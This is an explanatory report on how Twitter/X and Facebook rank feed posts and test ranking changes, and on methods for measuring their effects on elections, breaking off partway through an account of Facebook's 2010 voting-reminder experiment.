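# Testing social media ranking algorithms before launch: Twitter, Facebook and elections

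## How Twitter and Facebook rank posts and test changes

A ranking algorithm is the software that chooses and orders the posts in a social media user's feed. Laws and regulators usually call it a recommender system. Twitter opened in 2006 with a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. It introduced a ranked feed in 2016, some years after Facebook did. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X the next year. Facebook's parent company has been called Meta since 2021.

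Ranking matters because people read only a small fraction of the posts they could read. Twitter's own count in 2023 was about 500 million posts a day, while the average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today. The rules for picking those few posts keep changing, including during election campaigns. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes to X's recommendations, both meant to make more use of how long people spend on a post. A day later, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained the rollout or how much the new predictions would count relative to the old signals.

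### What happens when a user opens the feed

In March 2023, Twitter published much of its ranking code and a description of what happens each time someone opens the app. The system first picked about 1,500 candidates that might suit the user from hundreds of millions of recent posts. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they didn't. For followed accounts, a model called Real Graph estimated how likely the user was to interact with each author, and the system included more posts from authors with higher estimates. To find posts from other accounts, the system looked at what the user's contacts had engaged with. It also sorted users and posts into about 145,000 communities of shared interest and looked for posts popular in the user's own communities.

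A large model cannot score hundreds of millions of posts for every request, so a separate gathering step first narrows the field with a method that needs less computation. *TwERC* (Cai, 2023), a paper on Twitter's advertising recommendations, describes the split between gathering and heavy ranking as a balance between computation and quality. The split matters for testing because a change to the gathering step can remove a kind of post from view even when the scoring formula stays the same.

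For each candidate post, a neural network with about 48 million parameters then used thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate the probability that the user would take each of ten actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. Engineers call such measurable actions engagement. The system combined the ten probabilities into one score per post and sorted the posts by score.

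The system then removed some posts, including those from blocked accounts and those the user had already seen, and kept the feed from filling up with one kind of content. Finally, it mixed in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. According to Twitter, the whole sequence ran about five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average.

Facebook's feed follows the same basic steps, drawing candidate posts mainly from friends, groups and pages. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist quoted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found Twitter's heavy reward for replies very similar to the scoring Facebook had used since it reweighted its feed in 2018.

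### The score

The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum covers every action the model predicts. The network learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The company chooses the weights, which are the closest thing the system has to a written statement of the feed's purpose.

In the first published version of the weights, a like counted as half a repost, a reply as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75. The company soon revised the list. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives earlier weights of about −369 for a predicted report to the moderators and 75 for an answered reply.

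In this invented example, a user follows the accounts that published two posts. Post A is a photograph of a neighbour's garden, which the user will quite probably like and then forget. Post B mocks one party's voters, and the user probably won't like it but may well argue with it. The probabilities below are also invented, but the weights are from 2023.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
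|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.05% | −0.185 |
| **Score** | | | **0.33** | | **1.41** |

Post B scores more than four times as high, although the user is five times as likely to like Post A. Political quarrels can rise in the ranking without anyone at the company intending it, because the company chose to value conversation and arguments are a kind of conversation. The penalty for reports does little to stop this. The predicted chance that the user reports Post B would have to rise about sevenfold, to 0.34%, before the two posts scored the same.

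The weights multiply predictions of how likely one viewer is to take each action, such as liking or reporting a post. A rare action has a low predicted probability, so it needs a large weight to have much effect on the total. The weights are often misread as points for events that have already happened, which would mean that one report cancels hundreds of likes.

The 2023 formula apparently gave no credit for simply lingering on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that this was a good choice, because rewarding such involuntary signals spreads material that people stare at but would never choose to endorse. It also notes that platforms often adjust their weights, so any published table goes out of date.

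### X's Grok-based recommender

X has since rebuilt its ranking system around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 model of Musk's company xAI. Social Media Today reports that, according to Musk, AI alone has ranked posts since November 2025. In January 2026 the European Commission extended an existing inquiry into X to cover the switch.

X (2026) described the design in notes published with its code in May. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. To do this, Phoenix turns the user's history and every candidate post into lists of numbers and looks for close matches. It then predicts the user's actions, of which the May notes list fifteen, from a like to a block. The final score is the same weighted sum as before. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a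 win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes a researcher who contrasts Grok's predictions with a 2023 system built on actual counts of likes and shares, but Twitter's 2023 description already includes predicted probabilities.

X has, however, changed how it estimates the probabilities. It says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving the transformer to predict relevance from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that this moves decisions into networks that even the company's engineers do not fully understand. Reviewers can't read a learned model the way they read a rule, so they have to run it and examine its output to find anything to object to.

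When Phoenix scores a post, it can use the viewer's history but not the other candidate posts, so its predictions do not depend on what else is in the pool. A tester with access to the live model could therefore run the same political post with many different user histories and compare the predictions directly.

X has published the system in stages. On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to release the code within seven days and update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops*. That release left out the training data and, "for security reasons", the weights. The May release added a small trained model that anyone can run. In July, TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk had also promised to let outside reviewers check whether the live system matches the public code. On 13 August X published the weights in an update that made the public code 10 to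 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the August values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link to share, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. The published list has no separate term for a reply that the author answers. With these weights and the invented probabilities above, Post A gets 0.17 and Post B, the argumentative one, gets 0.21. Post B still leads narrowly, but a predicted chance of about one in a thousand that the user presses "not interested" on it would put it behind.

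That result depends on who wrote the posts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that in July X began to favour posts from mutual followers, people who follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code made with the help of AI, explains that the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual follower. Under that rule Post A scores 0.32 and Post B, the one that starts a quarrel, scores 1.11, so Post B regains most of its advantage.

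After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The system also lifts an occasional post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place to find out how people react to it. A filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with the country's electoral law.

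X has kept changing the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, tracked the "not interested" weight in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*: −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger, and both came in the last weeks before the midterms. The weight of a like rose to 0.708 over the same months. The algorithm now also counts time spent on a post, at 0.004 points a second in the August code. The Knight Institute had praised the absence of this kind of signal in 2023, and the change Musk announced in October would strengthen it.

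Outsiders thus know in some detail how X ranks posts, but they still cannot reproduce anyone's feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists gaps that include the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the way X assembles each user's history, and several safety-filtering cut-offs. All of these affect whether a given post reaches a given voter.

### How a change reaches users

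Large platforms follow a similar process to launch changes to a feed. An engineer first tries a change, such as a higher weight for replies or a retrained model, on stored data. The new version scores posts that users saw in the past, and the team checks whether it predicts how those users reacted better than the current version does. This test is quick and puts no users at risk, but it is limited because the data includes reactions only to posts that the old algorithm showed.

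If the result looks good, the team runs an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users, often one per cent or fewer, get the new version while the others keep the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the group averages that is too large to be chance must come from the change. The test typically runs for days or weeks. Managers and analysts then hold a launch review, where they discuss the results and debate trade-offs, such as a gain in replies against a rise in blocks. After approval, the company widens the release in steps and watches for faults. It may also keep a holdout group of users on the old version for months to measure effects that take time to appear.

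X's public code contains a mechanism that resembles a holdout. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it can withhold a fixed share of post-viewer pairs, and the default share is zero. Withholding scattered posts from all users helps measure the effects of those posts, but it can't show how a year of a new algorithm affects a person, because no one stays on the old algorithm.

Companies decide whether to launch a change mostly by using measures their servers already record: time spent, likes, replies, and whether people come back the next day. Writing for TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning software project, Twitter's engineers cited three signs that their ranking model was successful: users reported more satisfaction in surveys, had more conversations and were more likely to return. Satisfaction surveys capture some of what clicks miss, and their results can differ from click data.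 Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

These tests rarely measure effects on society, for practical as well as commercial reasons. Servers don't record how users voted or what they think of the other party, so the company would have to survey them, and few people answer surveys. Opinions change slowly, but teams want results in two weeks. The expected effect on any one person is small, so detecting it requires very large samples. Reviewers with growth targets also have little reason to request a measurement that could only delay the launch.

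Still, some of the necessary labels have existed. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes terms from the 2023 code that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. A company could use such a label to promote one side or only to measure how each test affected each side's reach, and the label's name does not show which. Measuring each side's reach is close to what an electoral check before launch would require.

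A/B tests can miss effects that matter a good deal for elections, because they rely on the assumption that a new version affects only the people who receive it. If a new feed makes 1% of users angrier, the other 99% read their angrier posts, and the comparison group becomes angrier too. Researchers call this spillover. It usually makes a test understate the full effect, since both groups move in the same direction. Authors also have no reason to change what they write for 1% of their audience, so they adapt only after the test is over and the change reaches everyone.

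Mistakes can change what users see, just as deliberate decisions can. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported in July that X had corrected a fault in its recommendations that may have filled feeds with material from accounts people did not follow. A review limited to deliberate changes would not have covered this fault.

Researchers outside the companies can seldom compare a new version of a ranking algorithm with the previous one, so they usually use the chronological feed as their baseline. PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools, notes that X's Following tab was chronological until November 2025, when X began to sort it by predicted engagement, though users can still choose the chronological version. A study that compares X's For You and Following tabs today therefore measures something different from the same study in 2023.

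### Routes from a feed to an election

A feed could alter an election in several ways, and a test for one can miss the others. The most direct way is through turnout. Reminders to vote, or seeing that friends have voted, might bring people to the polls, and a feed that ranks such posts low might keep some people at home. A change in turnout affects the result only if it is larger on one side than the other, so a company that tests for an effect on turnout would also need to know something about the political leanings of the people affected.

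Most people who worry about algorithms have vote choice in mind, but it is hard to shift because most voters in a national contest have a settled preference. Opinions on issues such as immigration or the conduct of a war are less settled. A feed might change those opinions without changing anyone's vote in the next election, or it might make voters care more about a subject on which one party is stronger.

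Political scientists measure hostility between parties as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. A feed full of posts like Post B could widen that gap without changing any votes. It could still do harm, for instance by making the losers less likely to accept the result.

Ranking can also change the information people see, including how much news they get, which outlets it comes from and how much of it is false. This is the easiest effect to test before a launch because it requires only the feed itself and no survey, but a change in what people see need not change what they believe. In a randomised experiment on X, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), the algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and it shifted their political attitudes. Switching people from the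 algorithmic feed back to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. If this holds generally, a company cannot count on undoing the political effect of a launch by withdrawing it.

Finally, ranking affects what people post. Politicians, journalists and campaigners watch what gets attention and produce more of it. When a reply counts ten times as much as a like in the ranking, a candidate has a reason to be provocative. The effect reaches voters who have never opened the app through speeches and news coverage, and an A/B test on readers cannot detect it.

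### How researchers state the size of an effect

Studies of these routes measure different things, from votes to feelings on a scale of 0 to 100, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which is the typical spread of an outcome among people. If warmth towards the other party has an SD of 20 points, a feed that lowers it by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. That is small for most purposes, but even smaller effects can decide a close election. In an evenly split two-party vote, an individual's choice, counted as 0 or 1, has an SD of 0.5, so an effect of 0.02 SD switches one voter in a hundred to the other party and changes the margin by two percentage points.

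Every estimate comes with a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With the usual 95% interval, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The interval's width depends mainly on the number of people in the study. With 2,000 in each group, it extends about 0.06 SD to either side of the estimate. If such a study estimates an effect of 0.03 SD, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.09, and the researchers will report no statistically significant effect. The data are consistent with no effect, and equally with an effect several times larger than needed to change the result of a close election.

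A simple two-group experiment needs about 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD). For an effect of 0.02 SD, that is roughly 39,000 people per group. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can assign that many in an afternoon, although getting them all to answer a survey is harder, and few university teams can do either.

An intention-to-treat analysis counts all users in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 users to a chronological feed and 400 of them switch back. Dropping the 400 would spoil the comparison that random assignment created, because people who switch back probably differ from those who stay, perhaps in how much they enjoy political fights. If the new feed changed the 600 who kept it by 0.10 SD and the others not at all, the intention-to-treat effect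 is 0.06 SD. Dividing that by 0.6, the share who complied, gives the 0.10 SD effect on those who kept the feed, provided that assignment alone did not affect the rest. The larger figure is often more relevant to a launch decision, because when a platform changes the ranking for everybody, most users have no old version to switch back to.

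## What a ranking algorithm should be tested for

Most complaints about social media and elections concern seven properties of the ranking algorithm. It should treat parties and candidates equally, and it should not raise or lower turnout more on one side than on the other. It should not add to the hostility between parties. It should show people accurate information about voting and candidates, and the feed should match what users say they value. Outsiders should not be able to manipulate it with coordinated accounts, and the platform's owner should not be able to secretly bias it. People who accept all seven still disagree about what each one means, so each needs a definition and a measure before anyone can test for it.

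### Amplification

The most common measure is amplification, which compares a post's reach under the ranking algorithm with its reach under some other arrangement, the baseline:

amplification = (reach under the algorithm ÷ reach under the baseline) − 1

Reach here is the share of users who see the post. If 90 of 1,000 users with the ranked feed see it, and 60 of 1,000 with a chronological feed do, the amplification is 90/60 − 1, or 50%. Zero means the algorithm makes no difference, and a negative figure means it reduces the post's reach. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) applied this ratio to political parties in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. They counted a tweet as seen once half of it had stayed on the screen for half a second.

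To compare two parties, a tester divides one party's amplification ratio by the other's. Suppose Party A's posts reach 60 users without the algorithm and 90 with it, a gain of 50%, while Party B's go from 60 to 66, a gain of 10%. The algorithm has given A an advantage of 1.5/1.1 − 1, or about 36%. If B had instead gone from 100 users to 110, A's advantage would still be 36%, but B would reach more people. Equal amplification and equal reach are therefore different standards. With 1,000 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval around A's 50% gain runs from about 10% to 105%, and the test has too few users to establish any difference between the parties.

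Results for a whole party can also differ from results for its members. Suppose parties A and B each have two candidates with separate audiences, and each candidate reaches 60 users in the chronological feed and 90 in the ranked one. All four candidates gain 50%. If A's candidates still reach separate audiences in the ranked feed, the party's reach rises from 120 users to 180. But if B's candidates now reach the same 90 users, their party's reach falls from 120 to 90, a 25% loss. Huszár and colleagues found a milder version of this in Twitter's data, where parties gained at different rates although individual politicians' gains showed no significant link to party.

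*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) adds a condition to the formula, which is that the comparison should hold user behaviour constant. If one party's posts get more views after a launch, the algorithm may favour them, or people may have become more interested in them. Random assignment solves most of this problem at first, but in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt to a new feed. Anyone reporting a two-week test should therefore make clear that it measures short-run amplification.

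### Equal treatment of parties and candidates

An algorithm could treat parties equally by applying the same rule to everyone or by amplifying comparable parties to a similar degree. When parties behave differently online, applying the same rule can amplify comparable parties to different degrees.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning accounts did in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, their type of verification and whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted them. This is consistent with an algorithm that promotes provocative posts whatever their politics, but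 the study is descriptive and can't prove it.

The main dispute about equal treatment is whether to make such adjustments. Defenders of the algorithm can say that any party is free to post agitating material. Critics can answer that the company chose to reward it, and that voters still see the unequal result. Both the adjusted and unadjusted figures are worth reporting, but adjusting for the owner's attention is hard to justify in a launch test, since favouritism by the owner is one of the things the test should detect.

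Averages over all users can hide some patterns. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of feed: one that preserves each user's existing mix, one that pushes both sides equally towards their own party, one that pushes one side further towards its own party than the other, and one that pushes everybody towards the same party. A feed that pushes both sides equally towards their own party has an average tilt of zero, so it would pass a test of party balance alone, even if it sharply increased hostility.

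### The choice of baseline

All these figures depend on the baseline. Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, compares a platform to a noticeboard outside a village shop, which amplifies every notice relative to having no board. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025) found no universal definition of amplification.

The chronological feed, researchers' usual choice, favours whoever posts most. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Dutch parliament, gives the example of a user who follows news outlets that post several times an hour and friends who post once a week. The friends' posts almost disappear from the feed. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) points out that chronological order also has no defence against spam. On Facebook, it isn't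 clear what a chronological feed would contain, because the designers would have to decide whether to include posts from groups, or posts that friends have commented on.

Giving every party equal exposure avoids rewarding parties for posting more, but it ignores what users chose to follow. In a country with eight parties, a committed Green voter would get seven-eighths of their political posts from other parties. Giving parties exposure in proportion to their votes respects the electorate's choice, but that choice was made at the previous election, so this method favours parties that are already large.

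A German case shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. For four weeks in January 2025, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, ran two test accounts on X that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. The table compares five parties' shares of the politicians' posts in X's For You feed with three baselines. The vote shares come from the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), and the figures in brackets are the results of applying the amplification formula to the shares.

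| Party | Share of feed | Share of accounts followed | Share of politicians' posts | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 37.9% | 12.5% (+203%) | 15.2% (+149%) | 20.8% (+82%) |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 10.6% | 10.9% (−3%) | 1.4% (+657%) | 5.0% (+113%) |
| CDU (centre right) | 9.9% | 14.1% (−30%) | 13.5% (−27%) | 22.6% (−56%) |
| Greens | 5.2% | 12.5% (−58%) | 23.3% (−78%) | 11.6% (−55%) |
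| SPD (centre left) | 1.0% | 14.1% (−93%) | 12.5% (−92%) | 16.4% (−94%) |

If a regulator tolerated deviations of up to 10%, the feed's treatment of the BSW would pass when measured against the accounts followed but fail badly against posts or votes. The AfD's surplus and the SPD's deficit are stronger findings because they appear whichever baseline is used. The votes column also uses an election result that nobody had in January. A test at the time would have used the 2021 election, when the SPD won 25.7%, the AfD won 10.4% and the BSW did not yet exist. A new party's baseline would be zero, so any exposure would count as infinite amplification.

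The obvious test before a launch is to compare the new algorithm with the version already running. This isolates the effect of the change, but it can miss a slow drift. If each of ten releases favours one party by 5% more than the release before, each passes a 10% limit, but the last favours the party by 63% more than the original version. A company would also need to compare each release with a fixed baseline.

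Another approach starts from what users would choose for themselves. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) found in simulations that users who blindly followed recommendations ended up with niche content, while those who chose according to their own tastes consumed less extreme material than they would have without a recommender. A test using accounts that click on whatever is recommended can therefore show amplification that real users would not experience.

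### Turnout

An algorithm has an uneven effect on turnout if it changes the chance of voting more among one party's supporters than among another's. Researchers measure this effect as the difference between the two changes. In the United States, they can often calculate it from public records, which show who voted but not whom they voted for. Elsewhere, they rely mostly on surveys.

Treating all users the same can affect parties differently. Suppose a feed shows every user the same reminder to vote, and it raises turnout by one percentage point among people who vote only occasionally. If Party A and Party B each have a million supporters, and occasional voters make up 40% of A's and 20% of B's, A gains 4,000 votes and B gains 2,000. Few people would call a non-partisan reminder unfair just because it works best on those who most need reminding. A ranking change with the same result is harder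 to defend, because no one openly decided to raise turnout.

Turnout is known only after the election, so a pre-launch test would have to look for warning signs in the feed. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports that during the 2022 US midterms, Twitter's algorithm cut the proportion of election-related posts shown to left-leaning accounts from 30.5% to 24.9%. The researchers found no such effect for neutral or right-leaning accounts. The algorithm also showed all three groups more posts by politicians, so a test that counted only those posts would have missed the imbalance. Neither count establishes that the algorithm kept anyone from voting.

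### Hostility between parties

Researchers usually measure hostility with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a party, a group or a person from 0 to 100 degrees. *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina, 2024) quotes the American wording, in which ratings above 50 are warm and favourable, ratings below 50 are unfavourable, and 50 is neither warm nor cold. A person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party gives a score for affective polarization.

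Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a score of 50, the gap between the two ratings. If randomly chosen users of a new algorithm average 75 and 22, while users of the old one average 75 and 25, the new algorithm has widened the gap by 3 degrees. Averages of 78 and 25 would widen it by the same amount without adding hostility, because people would only have become warmer towards their own party. A test for hostility should therefore report the rating of the other party separately.

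Changes of this size are realistic. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), people whose feeds contained more posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes rated the other party 2.48 degrees colder than a control group did. By the paper's estimate, that is equivalent to about 3.6 years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

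With more than two parties, testers must also decide who counts as the other side. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* examines this difficulty among several others. If a voter rates their own party 80 and three rivals 60, 40 and 10, the rivals' simple average is 36.7 and the gap is 43.3. The simple average gives a small and widely disliked party as much influence as a large one. If the rivals won 30%, 15% and 5% of the vote and the tester weights their ratings by vote share, their average rises to 49 and the gap falls to 31.

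Fiorina doubts that the thermometer measures hostility at all. A low rating may reflect disagreement about policy, and people can exaggerate without consequence, as sports fans do. In one American survey, about a fifth of baseball fans said they would be upset if their child married a fan of a rival team, not far below the share of partisans who object to an in-law from the other party. Random assignment answers part of this objection, because if both groups exaggerate equally, the exaggeration cancels out when the tester subtracts one average from the other. Random assignment doesn't help if the new feed leads people to exaggerate more, so a careful test would add a choice with something at stake, such as dividing money with a supporter of the other party.

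### Accurate information about voting and candidates

A simple measure of accuracy is the percentage of views of posts on a subject that go to false posts. It works well for voting procedure, because an electoral authority can say when the polls close and how to fill in a ballot. Ex and colleagues describe a Dutch post which claimed that voters for the joint list of GreenLeft and Labour had to tick two boxes. Doing so would have invalidated their votes.

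For a post such as a false voting instruction, the number of people who saw it, and how many of them later saw a correction, would be a better test than amplification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* separates content that platforms should not amplify at all from content, such as party politics, where the worry is unequal amplification. If a chronological feed would show a false voting instruction to 10,000 people and the algorithm shows it to 5,000, the amplification is −50%, which looks like a success even though 5,000 people may still spoil their ballots.

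Claims about candidates are harder to judge because many mix fact with opinion, and no electoral authority rules on a candidate's record. Stray and colleagues note that the measured amount of false news varies greatly with the definition. A company could publish its instructions to human raters and how often the raters agreed, but a party whose posts score badly will still dispute the raters' neutrality.

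### Agreement with what users say they value

Testers can check whether a feed matches users' values, and not only their clicks, by showing users posts from two feeds in random order and asking about each post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* did this with 806 Twitter users, using the first ten posts from each person's ranked and chronological feeds.

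A tester can also build the feed that a user's stated values would produce and compare its order with that of the real feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) did this for X users and found a mean rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. At 0.06, a pair of posts has only about a 53% chance of appearing in the same order in both feeds.

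A low correlation is not necessarily a fault. People may answer a survey as the person they would like to be, and they use recommenders partly to find things they didn't know to ask for. Stated values also conflict with each other. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that people had more trouble telling their own value-ranked feed from the ordinary one when they combined more values. Some users may also sincerely value posts that insult the other party, so a feed could pass this test but fail the one for hostility.

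### Resistance to coordinated manipulation

Ranking by engagement gives people a reason to fake engagement. Ex and colleagues describe operators who run hundreds of fake accounts that post similar messages, pay influencers, or buy likes from websites that sell them in packages with followers and comments. In 2024 Romania annulled a round of its elections over suspicions that such manipulation had favoured one candidate.

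The amplification formula works here too if the baseline is the same post without the attack. Suppose a post reaches 200 users in a closed test and 1,200 after testers add 500 fake likes. The attack amplified the post by 500%, and a new version of the algorithm that reduces this to 50% is more resistant. A company can run the test before launch on a copy of its system, without exposing any voter to the fake activity.

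The harder problem is distinguishing interference from legitimate campaigning, because campaigns and protest movements also ask supporters to post the same message at the same hour. Ex and colleagues reserve the term interference for foreign state actors who mislead people about who is behind a message or how popular it is. An algorithm can detect the pattern of activity but not the deception, so a very strict filter would also silence genuine volunteers. Publishing the exact test could also help attackers tune their methods to pass it.

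### Resistance to covert intervention by the owner

An owner intervenes covertly when the company gives a chosen account, party or subject undisclosed special treatment. Ex and colleagues recount reports that in 2023 Musk had staff raise the visibility of his posts a thousandfold after a post by President Joe Biden outperformed one of his.

Reach alone can't prove this kind of intervention. In a politically balanced part of Efstratiou and colleagues' sample, Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the ranked feeds of 179, an amplification of 90%. Biden's official presidential account went from 74 to 68. But Musk's was also the account that most participants followed, and a popular author may rank highly under the ordinary rules. A tester with access to the system can check more directly by submitting the same post under different authors' names and comparing the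 scores. The scores will still differ, because the algorithm legitimately uses each author's history, but a jump for one named person would need an explanation. An owner can also order a change the day after launch, so a permanent record of changes is needed as well as a test.

Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* argues that a political tilt is a problem even when it is open, because large platforms affect whether parties compete on equal terms, especially among people with no declared political interest. Several of the studies it reviews found that accounts with little or no political activity still received mostly right-leaning political material. Some people disagree, on the grounds that private platforms may promote what they like and that users of Donald Trump's Truth Social or Musk's X know what they are getting. That argument doesn't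 justify secret changes, so someone who accepts it can still support this test.

### Where the properties conflict

Efstratiou and colleagues found that people of the same party had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their ranked ones. Users' own choices had produced the more partisan feed. A platform that added political diversity would therefore do better on a test for diversity but worse on a test for respecting users' choices.

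Reducing hostility can likewise make the treatment of parties less equal. Suppose 40% of Party A's posts and 20% of Party B's attack the other side, and a new algorithm halves the reach of such posts. If all posts had the same reach before, A loses 20% of its total reach and B loses 10%, so A's reach falls by 11% relative to B's. Reducing hostility can also reduce political mobilization, because anger at a government is one reason people campaign and vote. An opposition party usually has more to be angry about, so a company that wants calmer users might help whoever is in office.

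*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) argues that recommender systems need separate measures for the different groups they affect, because the groups' goals compete. For a political feed, these groups would include readers, candidates and people who don't use the app but are affected by the election result. Separate measures at least show the trade-offs between groups that a single overall score hides in its weights.

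### Who should set the standard

Letting users choose makes sense for properties that mainly affect the person reading. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built controls that let people raise or lower the weight of 19 values in their own feeds. But individual users can't settle how much hostility or false information about voting is acceptable, because much of the harm falls on other people.

Companies have the data and engineers to test their ranking algorithms, but in the United States they can claim that ranking is editorial speech that the government may not direct. The law professor Nita Farahany says the question is unsettled. Moderation decisions about particular posts are almost certainly protected, but Justice Samuel Alito has warned against equating secret algorithms with newspaper editors. Companies also have a commercial conflict of interest. In the reranking research that Ex and colleagues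 cite, moving divisive posts down the feed reduced hostility but also cut the time people spent on X.

Regulators can compel disclosure and compare companies. According to Democracy Reporting International's reading of the EU's Digital Services Act, they can require platforms to assess risks to elections but have no explicit power to demand balance between parties. Stray and colleagues would keep the word "amplification" out of legislation, because a court would have to choose a baseline for measuring it, and a law broad enough to avoid that choice could restrict the distribution of lawful speech.

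Lazar objects that neither owners nor the oversight boards they appoint have democratic authority over public debate. This favours elected bodies, but their members have a personal stake in the result. Efstratiou and colleagues mention that the US Federal Trade Commission, under President Trump, opened an investigation into alleged censorship of conservatives, while several studies reported that Twitter's algorithm gave right-leaning accounts more reach. A legislature that set the baseline by vote share would also reserve most of the exposure for its own members' parties.

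The case for outside authority is strongest for false voting instructions, where an electoral commission already knows the right answer, and weakest for party balance, where every baseline favours someone. Tech Policy Press' *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms* proposes live public "nutrition labels" that would show who is gaining exposure, including during elections. These labels could show results under several baselines side by side, so parties and voters could debate the standard using the same figures.

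## The companies' own tests and records

Twitter and Facebook can test a feed on millions of real users before releasing it to everyone, and at times they have measured political effects as well as engagement. The public knows about this work from a few published papers and from internal documents, many of which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. The tests date from 2010 to 2020. Both companies have changed their ranking since, so the results describe earlier versions, but a company could repeat most of the methods today.

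### Facebook's voting messages

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly assigned every American adult who opened the site to one of three groups, according to *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,044 people saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message.

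The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records to find out who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw nothing (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72). The message without faces made no measurable difference.

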